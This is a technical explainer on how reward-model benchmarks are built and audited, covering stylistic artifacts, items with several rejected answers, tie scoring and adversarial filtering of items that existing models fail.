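In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark for artifacts. It has 2,830 pairs, each with a real user's question and a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer to satisfy the list and the rejected answer to avoid it. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5.

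For the benchmark's main results, Ma and colleagues withhold the user's history from the reward models, as they normally do, because adding it in raw form made scores worse. Most of the models still scored between 60 and 75%, above the 50% that might be expected from a model that knows nothing about the user. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's actual list, it scored 98 to 99%.

They attribute the above-chance scores to wishes that most people share. In one example, the user has a problem at work, and the list of wishes includes communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer encourages that conversation, while the rejected one turns to technical matters, so anyone might prefer the chosen answer. The raters also found the chosen answers slightly better in general, rating their helpfulness at about 4.9, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Both effects mean that part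 of the score has nothing to do with personal taste, though neither is an artifact.

In the first of the audit's three parts, Ma and colleagues measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, which compares the individual words in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The two answers in a pair scored about 0.4 against each other. The chosen answers overlapped with the user's list 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones did. They conclude that the answers are close in style and differ in how well they meet the user's wishes.

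The second part of that conclusion is reasonable, but overlap is a poor test for artifacts. In the case of the boxed answers, adding a box to one answer and a heading to the other barely changes their vocabulary but reveals the label every time.

Next, they trained two logistic regression classifiers and tested them on a held-out fifth of the users. Each user has only one question, so splitting by user also splits by prompt. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures of style: number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

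| Predictor | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Five measures of style | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Six conventional reward models, lowest to highest | 48.5–66.6 | 59.0–71.7 | 55.8–75.0 |

On a benchmark with no stylistic shortcut, both classifiers would score 50%. The held-out sets have roughly 150 to 215 pairs, so all six results are at least three standard errors above chance. Ma and colleagues nevertheless take the fact that neither classifier exceeds 65% as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. In Arts, the function-word classifier beat four of the six reward models, although it had the advantage of training on pairs from the same benchmark.

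The description also suggests that the classifiers labelled one answer at a time, which is harder than comparing two. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve for each kind of answer, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs, or more if answers to the same question tend to have similar scores. A classifier using only style would then do about as well as a good reward model on this benchmark.

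Some of this signal may reflect real differences in quality. Lists of function words usually include "you" and "your", and an answer that addresses the user's situation will probably use them more. The classifiers show that style correlates with the label, but they don't show that the correlation is spurious.

Finally, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote every answer in different words, and six reward models scored the new versions. The largest change in accuracy was 2.1 points, within the margin of error of about 3 points. This is good evidence that particular phrases don't decide the results. The evidence is weaker for length and number of sentences, which a paraphrase may preserve. Ma and colleagues also report only overall accuracy, so pairs that models newly got right could offset pairs they newly got wrong. The "original" scores in this test also don't always match the benchmark's main results.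 Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 68.5% in the main results but 62.0% here, a much larger difference than paraphrasing caused.

### When a score above chance is harmless

A reward model that scores 80% with a blank prompt may be very good at spotting mistakes. In RM-Bench's item about Schrödinger's cat, the answer that says "entanglement" is false whatever the prompt, just as a program with a syntax error is broken whatever the prompt. A perfect judge could score 100% on pairs like these from the answers alone, so removing every pair that a response-only model solved would discard good tests of factual knowledge.

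The longest-answer rule and the surface-feature classifier are easier to interpret because neither can detect a false statement. If they beat chance, surface features correlate with the label. That correlation may still arise naturally, as when a helpful reply is longer than a refusal.

Off-topic pairs, in which the rejected answer responds to a different question, are best suited to a prompt-free test. Each answer may be good for its own question, so only the prompt determines which is better. If a reward model does well on these pairs with a blank prompt, it must be using a cue it shouldn't. In LLMBar's Neighbor set, for example, a scorer that favored less polished answers would probably beat chance without reading the prompt.

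The same test could show whether training on the OffsetBias pairs teaches a reward model to compare the answer with the question or only to give lower scores to prose that sounds like GPT-4. With a blank prompt, a model that relies on the comparison should drop to chance accuracy, while one that penalizes GPT-4's style should keep most of its accuracy on similar pairs.

A benchmark can also rule out such cues by using every off-topic pair twice. Let y be a good answer to prompt x, and y′ a good answer to a similar prompt x′. One item has prompt x, with y as the chosen answer and y′ as the rejected one. The other has prompt x′, with y′ chosen and y rejected. A scorer that ignores the prompt gives each answer the same score in both items, so it passes one and fails the other. Its accuracy is therefore exactly 50%, apart from ties, even if its scores depend on length, layout or authorship.

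### What a score at chance leaves open

A baseline that scores 50% rules out only differences in the features it measures. The function-word classifier would not detect the boxes in RewardBench, and the five style measures would register them only as a slight change in punctuation. The feature list in *Patterning in Practice* would detect the artifact because it counts headings, and "# Answer" is one.

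Other cues are harder to list. *Patterning in Practice* shows mathematics pairs from the Skywork training data in which the rejected answers contain stray markers like those that separate turns in a chat. A person reading the pairs would spot these at once, but a count of words and paragraphs would miss them. The generator's identity can also be a cue. Malik and colleagues found that reward models lean slightly towards answers from their own base model, and that training on Tulu preference data increases the preference for Tulu's answers. If one generator wrote most of the chosen answers, reward models related to it would gain an advantage that no length rule could detect.

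It is hard to show that a small benchmark has no artifacts. Testing a classifier on a fifth of JudgeBench's 350 pairs would use only 70 pairs, giving a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Rotating the held-out fifth until every pair has been tested reduces the margin to about 5 points, which is still wide enough to hide a modest artifact.

A benchmark with an artifact can still be useful. *HypoNLI* (2020) compares each inference model's accuracy on easy and hard subsets of the data to see how much the model relies on the hypothesis alone. Reward model benchmarks could do the same by reporting accuracy separately for the pairs that a surface-feature classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. This requires no new answers or labels, and it would show which reward models do well only on the pairs the classifier gets right.

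## What changes when an item has several rejected answers?

A reward model can rank a pair correctly and still have a serious weakness, because it might have scored a different rejected answer above the chosen one. This matters in best-of-N sampling, where the system samples many answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model gives a bad answer the highest score out of 16, the system returns that answer, however well the model orders the other 15.

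*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2024) criticises RewardBench's mathematics pairs because a single comparison shows only an isolated case. Its benchmark, RewardMATH, compares each correct solution with nine incorrect ones. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) compares a winning answer with a list of losing ones, and RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) uses three rejected answers in five of its six domains. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024), has the most answers, with 32 for every prompt in its correctness part.

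| Benchmark | Size | Answers per item | Source of the losers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | 483 problems | 1 correct, 9 incorrect | Wrong solutions from several language models | 10% |
| RMB, best-of-N set | Built from about 3,200 prompts | 1 winner, at least 2 losers | Answers to the same prompt with lower grades from GPT-4 | 33% at most |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 1,763 prompts | 1 chosen, 3 rejected | A different method in each domain | 25% |
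| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts | 32, of which several are correct | The same model's failed attempts | The share of correct answers |

The first three use best-of-k items, which have one chosen answer among k candidates. A random scorer is equally likely to rank any of the k answers first, so the chance level is 1/k.

### Lower scores, further apart

Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error from a bell curve, and call the standard deviation of these errors the noise, s. If the chosen answer is better than every rejected one by the same gap g, the probability of passing an item with k answers is

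P(pass) = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z + g/s)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

Here z is the error in the chosen answer's score, in units of s, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the share of the area under that curve to the left of a given point. For a given z, Φ(z + g/s) is the probability that any one rejected answer scores lower than the chosen one. Raising it to the power k − 1 gives the probability that all the rejected answers score lower, and the integral averages this over z.

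The table gives results for a gap of 1.7 and two reward models, with noise of 1 and 1.5.

| Answers per item | Noise 1 | Noise 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.5% | 78.9% | 10 points |
| 4 | 75.4% | 59.4% | 16 points |
| 10 | 57.7% | 38.4% | 19 points |

Both models score lower on items with more answers, and the difference between their scores grows. Most of that growth comes from the first two extra answers.

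The first model's best-of-4 accuracy is 75.4%, higher than the 69% obtained by cubing its pair accuracy of 88.5%. Cubing would be correct if the chosen answer's three comparisons were independent, but all three use the same score for the chosen answer. A chosen answer that beats one rejected answer probably has a high score, so it is more likely to beat the next. In this example, the probability is 88.5% for the first comparison, 91.5% for the second if the first succeeds, and 93.1% for the third if both succeed, which multiply to 75.4%. The error is even clearer with random scoring, where cubing 50% gives 12.5% but the chance level is 25%.

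The wider difference is partly offset because results near the middle of the scale also vary more by chance. If the two models' errors are independent, a benchmark needs about 1.7 pairs to separate them as reliably as one best-of-4 item does. Those pairs contain only 3.4 answers, so pairs do slightly better for the same number of answers. By the same calculation, treating the four answers as three pairs that share a chosen answer and averaging the results would separate the models slightly better than the all-or-nothing rule, which treats losing one comparison the same as losing all three. The format is therefore useful mainly because it gets more comparisons out of each prompt and chosen answer, which are often the expensive parts to produce.

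Real benchmarks rarely differ only in the number of rejected answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on RewardBench's pairs and RewardBench 2's best-of-4 items. Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% on the pairs and 57.0% on the best-of-4 items, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.7% and 68.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead grew from 7 points to 11, as the calculation would suggest, but the items were also different. Under the noise model, a judge that scores 82.4% on pairs would score about 65% on best-of-4 items with the same gap. The format could therefore explain about 17 of the 25 points that Qwen3-8B lost, and harder items could explain the rest. This estimate is rough because real gaps vary from item to item.

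### RewardMATH

RewardMATH makes two changes at once to RewardBench's mathematics pairs. It adds eight incorrect solutions per problem, and it makes the correct solution look more like the incorrect ones. *AceMath* (2024) explains that RewardBench pairs a human-written correct solution with a wrong one from GPT-4, and that people write shorter, less detailed solutions than GPT-4 does. Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution.

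According to *AceMath*, accuracy on the RewardBench pairs exceeds 95%, while most reward models get only about 30% or less on RewardMATH. The number of rejected answers can't explain the whole drop, because under the noise model, a reward model with 95% accuracy on pairs would still get about 77% against nine rejected answers of the same quality. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from removing the difference in style, though the new incorrect solutions may also be harder to spot.

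The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a more direct test, in which the researchers combined chosen and rejected solutions from the two benchmarks. They conclude that matching the solutions' style makes it harder for a reward model to succeed through a shortcut, and that comparing against many incorrect solutions makes the result more reliable. They also report that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of using the reward models, while RewardBench scores correlated weakly or hardly at all.

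The models' ranking also changed. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was among the best in their RewardBench comparison, but on RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. The number of rejected answers alone doesn't easily explain this reversal. If the models differed only in their amount of noise, as in the calculation above, adding rejected answers would lower every score but leave the ranking unchanged. For the ranking to reverse, the models must respond to different features, such as the brevity of a human solution.

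*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) turns RewardMATH back into pairs by picking one of the nine incorrect solutions at random for each problem. This restores the chance level of 50% but keeps the rewritten correct solution. Scoring a reward model on RewardBench's pairs, these pairs and the full RewardMATH items would show roughly how much of its lost accuracy comes from each change.

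Accuracy gives credit only when the correct solution ranks first among ten, so the benchmark also has a more lenient measure, the mean reciprocal rank. The correct solution earns 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the score is the average over all problems. A reward model that always ranks the correct solution second has an accuracy of zero but a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5. Random scoring gives a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.29.

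### RMB's lists of losers

RMB has a best-of-N set in addition to its more than 18,000 pairs. Fourteen language models, ranging from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, answered prompts from real users, and GPT-4 graded each answer on a five-point scale. An answer can be a winner if it has a higher grade than at least two other answers to the same prompt. Each item consists of the prompt, one winner and a list of answers with lower grades. Because a prompt can have several winners, two items may share most of their answers, so the number of items overstates the amount of independent evidence.

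The rejected answers come from the ordinary output of many models, so they can be poor in different ways. But this rule doesn't keep the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers constant. In one item, the chosen answer may score 5 and the rejected answers 2 or 3, while in another the chosen answer scores only slightly higher than the rest.

Scoring models give each answer one score. Generative judges instead compare the chosen answer with each rejected answer separately, without a shared score for the chosen answer. On items with two rejected answers, a judge that decided each comparison by a coin toss would pass 25%, while a model that assigned random scores would pass 33%.

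The published results suggest that this difference matters. The table shows accuracy on the harmlessness half of the benchmark, which tests responses to dangerous requests. The third column is the pair accuracy squared, which is how often a model would get both of two independent comparisons right.

| Model | Pairs | Pair accuracy squared | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B (scores) | 79.5 | 63.2 | 67.4 |
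| Eurus-RM-7B (scores) | 69.3 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (scores) | 66.3 | 44.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o (compares) | 81.4 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (compares) | 76.4 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (compares) | 66.1 | 43.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (compares) | 65.3 | 42.6 | 26.7 |

All eight scoring models that Zhou and colleagues tested had a list accuracy above the square of their pair accuracy, even though every list has at least two rejected answers. Several of the judges did much worse. ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro were almost level on pairs but 20 points apart on lists. One would expect this pattern if a shared score links the comparisons, but it doesn't prove it, because the pairs and lists don't contain exactly the same comparisons. A ranking that includes both judges and scoring models can therefore depend on whether they are tested on pairs or lists.

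Zhou and colleagues consider the lists a harder and more effective test than the pairs. They find that list accuracy correlates better than pair accuracy with how well a reward model picks answers in best-of-N sampling on other benchmarks. This is plausible because both tasks require picking the best of several answers. The correlation is weaker evidence about policy training, where the language model also learns from the scores of answers that don't come first.

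### One chosen answer against three

RewardBench 2 gets its three rejected answers by a method suited to the domain. They include answers with planted errors, failed attempts and answers to altered prompts. In the 450 safety items, the chosen answer declines a request and the three rejected answers comply with it. For example, when a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, the chosen answer refuses and mentions the health risks, while each rejected answer starts to explain how to build one.

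Most newer language models declined the requests they should have, so Malik and colleagues had trouble finding three bad answers per prompt. They added older, smaller and deliberately less safe models, and used system prompts to get harmful answers from other models. They also left out categories of request on which developers reasonably disagree, and checked every item by hand.

The chosen safety answer is always a refusal, so a scorer that favoured refusals regardless of the prompt would do very well. RM-Bench guards against this by including harmless prompts that sound alarming, but the safety domain, as Malik and colleagues describe it, has no equivalent.

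Using the same method to produce all three rejected answers creates another possible shortcut. In the tattoo gun item, three answers help and one doesn't, and in the triangle item, three answers say "obtuse" and one says "acute". A judge that sees all four answers together could often succeed by choosing the odd one out, though a reward model that scores each answer separately can't do this. Nobody seems to have measured how much this shortcut helps, but asking a judge to pick the odd one out without seeing the prompt would be an easy check.

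*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in a benchmark of questions about images. Eight models answered each of 240 prompts, people ranked all eight answers, and the researchers drew four of them at random. No single method produced the rejected answers, so the way they were made shouldn't cause the best answer to stand out. The drawback is that difficulty depends on which four are drawn. In half of all possible draws, the top two answers are adjacent in the full ranking, while in the rest at least one other answer ranks between them.

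Yang and colleagues also built a reward model that reads all the candidate answers at once and compared it with a version that scores them one by one. With both built on Qwen3-VL-4B, reading the answers together raised best-of-4 accuracy from 49.6% to 58.8% on images and from 40.6% to 47.5% on videos, but lowered accuracy on three of four benchmarks made of pairs. A reward model's training format can therefore affect how well it does on each kind of item.

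Malik and colleagues gave each RewardBench 2 item four answers mainly to lower the chance level, which leaves more room between random scoring and a strong result. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench, but models rank similarly on the two benchmarks. Across 17 reward models the researchers trained, the correlation between the benchmarks was 0.97. Three of these models scored very low because the researchers deliberately trained them on reversed preferences, and such extremes inflate a correlation. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores is still about 0.90. The agreement was weaker for other developers' models, perhaps because some of them were tuned to the older benchmark.

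### Thirty-two answers and a curve

PPE has no fixed chosen answer. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five benchmarks with automatic checks, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA), code (MBPP-Plus) and precise instructions (IFEval). Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, 32 times per prompt. The right and wrong answers in each set of 32 come from the same model, so the wrong ones are that model's natural errors.

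The researchers then dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, with exceptions where few options were valid. The remaining prompts normally have between 4 and 28 correct answers out of 32. The lower limit is meant to exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but it only partly does so. A model guessing among ten options will get at least four of 32 right about 40% of the time. With four options, as in GPQA, guessing gives eight correct answers on average, which is well inside the limits.

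Scoring imitates best-of-N sampling. For each K from 1 to 32, the evaluation draws K of the 32 answers at random, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and records whether it is correct. The average over many draws gives one point on a curve of accuracy against K. At K = 1 there is only one answer to select, so every reward model starts at the generator's own accuracy. Random scoring stays at that accuracy as K grows, while a perfect reward model selects a correct answer whenever the draw contains one.

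The curve can expose a fault that pairs nearly miss. Imagine a prompt with 16 correct and 16 wrong answers. A reward model scores every correct answer above 15 of the wrong ones, but gives the highest score of all to the remaining wrong answer. It gets 94% of the possible pairs right, yet its curve looks like this:

| Answers drawn (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This reward model | 50% | 73% | 84% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
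| A perfect reward model | 50% | 76% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Drawing more answers helps at first because the draw is more likely to include a correct one, but eventually hurts because it is also more likely to include the overrated one. Frick and colleagues show that many reward models' curves turn down in this way on the code prompts. If the same 32 answers were used to build fixed items, this reward model would fail every item that included the overrated answer, so it would pass 81% of items with three losers and 44% of those with nine. The strongest argument for having many losers is that a rare failure may hardly affect accuracy on pairs but still dominate the result when a system chooses from a large sample.

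Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers.

- The maximum is the highest point on the curve, here 84%. It ignores any later decline.
- The end score is the value at K = 32, here zero.
- The error against the ground truth is the squared difference between the correctness of the chosen answer and that of the best one available, averaged over all K. As correctness is always 0 or 1, this is simply how often the reward model picks a wrong answer when a right one was available.

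The curves are impractical for generative judges, which can't easily compare 32 answers at once. The researchers therefore also drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A reward model called Athene-RM-70B had the best average accuracy on these pairs, at 69%.

The pair results suggest that chosen answers in the code set are usually shorter than rejected ones. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently prefers longer answers, scored only 31% there, compared with 48 to 52% on the other four sets. Always choosing the shorter answer should therefore score about 69% on the code set, more than every listed model except Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which got 74%. Length predicted the label even though all 32 answers came from the same model.

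### Faulty items and wasted losers

Every additional rejected answer is another chance for a labelling mistake. If each rejected answer independently has a 5% chance of being as good as the chosen one, the expected share of faulty items is 1 − 0.95ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the total number of answers per item. On those items, even a perfect reward model can only guess among the equally good answers.

| Answers per item | Items with an acceptable "rejected" answer | Highest accuracy to expect |
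|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 37% | 80.3% |

Adding rejected answers is therefore safest where the label depends on a reliable check, such as a known final answer or a unit test. Nine solutions can be rejected this way almost as safely as one. For an open question, someone has to check each rejected answer separately. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand in three of the five domains where items have three rejected answers.

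An extra rejected answer can also add almost no difficulty if it is much worse than the chosen one. In the example with a gap of 1.7, the reward model with noise of 1 passes 81.0% of items with two rejected answers. Adding a third that is worse than the chosen answer by 5 leaves accuracy at 81.0% to the nearest tenth, so the best-of-4 item is as easy as a best-of-3 item. The 25% chance level is also misleading, because a reward model that can only rule out the worst answer and guesses among the rest will score 33%. Benchmark makers could find these easy rejected answers by counting how many reward models score each one above the chosen answer.

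### When a judge gives several answers the same grade

When a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, ties become more likely as the number of answers grows. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties because they found that judges tended to give several of the four candidates the same grade. The judge gets half a point if the chosen answer shares the top grade with one other answer, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if it shares it with all three. The judge would average the same score by breaking ties at random, so one that gives every answer a 7 gets 25%, the chance level.

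Under RewardMATH's rule, the correct solution must score higher than all the others, so a judge that gives every solution the same grade would get zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most language models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero for this reason when they graded the solutions one at a time. Under the part-credit rule, such a judge would score 10%. A score near zero could suggest that the judge ranks wrong solutions above the correct one, when it actually gave them all the same grade.

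Malik and colleagues also tried showing each judge all four answers and asking for the best one, which removes most ties. For each judge, they report whichever method gave the higher score. This is fair to judges that work badly with one of the prompts, but picking the better result on the test itself gives judges a slight advantage over reward models, which get only one attempt.

### Several correct answers

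Best-of-k items assume a single best answer, but "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" has an arbitrary preference, and a policy trained with it may learn to answer "red" every time. RewardBench 2 tests for this with 102 prompts in its Ties domain. The researchers wrote the items by hand with some help from language models, and some prompts have more than 20 answers.

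The score has two parts. For the first, every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one. For the second, the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If C is the set of scores for correct answers and W the set for wrong ones, a natural way to write the two conditions is

1. min(C) > max(W)
2. min(C) − max(W) > max(C) − min(C)

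Here are three invented reward models and their scores for five answers to the rainbow question:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (correct) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Beige (wrong) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin, min(C) − max(W) | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Spread, max(C) − min(C) | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

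Model A meets both conditions. Model B gets the order right but fails the second, because it separates red from violet by much more than violet from brown. Model C fails both, since it scores brown above violet. Malik and colleagues combine the two parts with weights they don't specify. With equal weights, the three models would get 100%, 50% and 0% on this item.

An ordinary best-of-4 item with red as the chosen answer and three wrong colours would not distinguish these three models, since they all score red highest. The second condition also avoids a problem with comparing margins across reward models, because doubling all of a model's scores doubles both its margin and its spread, leaving the result unchanged.

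Random scoring rarely passes the first part. It succeeds one time in ten with three correct and two wrong answers, and one time in 3,432 with seven of each. The Ties domain therefore does not have a 25% chance level. RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts.

Equal grades can be an advantage here. A judge that gives every real rainbow colour a 10 and every other colour a 2 has a margin of 8 and a spread of zero, so it meets both conditions. With the same coarse grading, the judge would lose points on a best-of-4 item whenever a rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one.

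## What happens when items are selected because existing models fail them?

Some benchmark makers run existing models on all the items they have collected and keep only those that the models get wrong or have difficulty with. This process, called adversarial filtering, has four steps.

1. Build a pool of candidate items, much larger than the benchmark needs.
2. Have one or more existing models, the filter models, judge every item.
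3. Keep the items that the filter models fail or do badly on.
4. Have people check the labels of the remaining items.

Selecting items that existing models fail produces a hard test and saves labour. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which tests language models for social bias, gives both reasons. People had to check every item in the final set, and reading large amounts of offensive text is expensive and distressing, so discarding most of the pool beforehand helped.

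Several benchmarks already discussed select for difficulty. LLMBar dropped adversarial pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. JudgeBench instead kept questions that the model generating the answers answered inconsistently, whether or not any judge failed them.

### From SWAG to AFLite

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering for a test of common sense. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, one of them real. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. The researchers trained a group of simple classifiers to spot wrong endings from surface features such as length and common words. They replaced the endings that the classifiers caught with more convincing ones, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance. Crowd workers then checked the results. People scored 88% on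 the test, and the best models scored below 60%.

A new language model, BERT, soon reached 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT could score 74.8% when given only the endings, so they evidently still contained artifacts that the simple classifiers had missed. Filtering the same endings with BERT didn't solve the problem, because its accuracy never fell below about 75%. The model that wrote the endings was too weak to produce enough convincing ones. The HellaSwag dataset was therefore built with a better generator as well as a stronger filter. People scored 95.6% on it, while every model tested scored below 50%.

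SWAG and HellaSwag keep the question and replace its wrong answers. AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed in detail, drops whole items instead. A language model first turns each item into a list of numbers. The algorithm then splits the data at random many times, trains a simple classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the rest. Each item i gets a predictability score,

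p(i) = correct predictions for item i / all predictions for item i

The algorithm removes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, this lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of a version that read only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so filtering removed many of the artifacts that a response-only baseline would detect. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

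### Two filtered reward model benchmarks

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests how well vision-language models, which read both text and images, judge pairs of answers to questions about images. Most of its 1,250 pairs were selected from five existing preference datasets by adversarial filtering. Four small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged each candidate pair three times with the answers in random order, and each model's majority choice counted as its verdict. The filter kept a pair only if all four models got it wrong.

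According to conference slides by Li and colleagues, 3,785 of about 100,000 pairs (3.8%) passed the filter. People then removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs that differed only in style. They also removed items with poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge. That left 932 pairs, about a quarter of the filtered pairs and less than 1% of the pool. The benchmark's other 318 pairs test reasoning, using commercial models' answers to exam and mathematics questions. These pairs were included without requiring that any model fail them.

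The table shows accuracy on the three parts of the benchmark. The hallucination pairs test whether a judge detects false claims about what is in an image.

| Model | General (183 pairs) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.6 | 41.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
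| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (a filter model) | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |

The selection certainly made the test harder. On randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%.

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a milder rule. Its 1,136 pairs test whether a model can judge a single step in a longer task, such as using a website, driving a car or planning a trip. Ten models answered each query, and the researchers formed ten pairs per query, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Three small filter models judged every pair in both orders, giving six verdicts per pair. The researchers then kept pairs of medium or high difficulty relative to the others for the same query, so an easy query can stay in the benchmark with one of its harder pairs.

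Three graduate students then removed pairs with wrong labels. Men and colleagues describe two rounds of filtering, which cut the set from 1,443 entries to 1,136. They call the remaining pairs "middle or difficult" in one passage and mainly medium in another, so it isn't entirely clear how hard those pairs were. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 61.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 61.4%.

### How a filter collects wrong labels

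Keeping only the pairs that a good filter model fails raises the share of mislabelled pairs, because the model prefers the better answer and so fails nearly all the pairs with wrong labels but few of the others. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs, 50 of them mislabelled, and the filter model picks the better answer 90% of the time. It fails 95 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. Mislabelled pairs therefore make up 32% of the 140 pairs kept, compared with 5% of the pool.

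In general, if e is the share of wrong labels in the pool and a is the filter model's real accuracy, the share of wrong labels in the kept set is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

A more accurate filter model makes the problem worse:

| Filter model's accuracy | Pairs kept out of 1,000 | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 410 | 7% |
| 80% | 230 | 17% |
| 90% | 140 | 32% |
| 95% | 95 | 50% |
| 99% | 59 | 84% |

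Wrong labels also make the benchmark worse at separating reward models. In the example with a 90% filter, a perfect reward model would score 68% on the kept set, and one that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the filter's, would score 64%. On the unfiltered pool they would score 95% and 86%, so filtering shrinks the gap from 9 points to less than 4.

This calculation assumes that all the good pairs are equally hard. In practice, some are hard for nearly every model, and benchmark makers hope to find those. If difficulty weren't shared between models, filtering would only concentrate the bad labels.

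In VL-RewardBench, annotators rejected 75% of the pairs that survived the filter. Gemini's score of over 95% on random pairs suggests that seriously flawed pairs were fairly rare in the original pool, unless the researchers had cleaned the random sample too. Not every rejected pair had a wrong label, since some had a blurry image or two equally good answers. Still, it's hard to explain such a high share of unusable pairs unless the filter had concentrated them.

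Much of the apparent difficulty of HellaSwag's video-caption questions came from faulty items. After filtering, people scored only 60% on these questions because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Zellers and colleagues replaced those endings over several rounds of checks, and human accuracy rose to 94%. The accuracy of BERT-Large, the model used for filtering, also rose, from 25.5% to more than 50%.

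### Why filter models and their relatives score low

When a benchmark keeps only the pairs a model failed, that model's score on them no longer measures its general ability. Qwen2-VL-7B had failed every general and hallucination pair in VL-RewardBench, so it would score zero on them if its verdicts never changed. It scored 31.6% on the general pairs and 19.1% on the hallucination pairs because answer order and random variation changed some verdicts. On the reasoning pairs, which were not selected for failure, it scored 51.1%.

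Qwen2-VL-7B judges only about 19% of the hallucination pairs correctly, so reversing all its verdicts would raise its score to about 81%, higher than any model in the table. Many of the weaker models score far below random guessing, largely because of how the researchers chose the pairs, although Li and colleagues describe these models as struggling to beat it.

The penalty may extend to related models. Qwen2-VL-72B is from the same family as the filter model but has ten times as many parameters. It was only 4 points behind Llama 3.2 90B on the reasoning pairs but 24 points behind on hallucination. Being related to a filter model can't be the only reason for a low score, though, because Phi-3.5-Vision wasn't a filter model either and got only 22.4% on hallucination. Li and colleagues argue that when several small models all fail a pair, the cause is usually a weakness that many models share,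 and Phi's score supports this.

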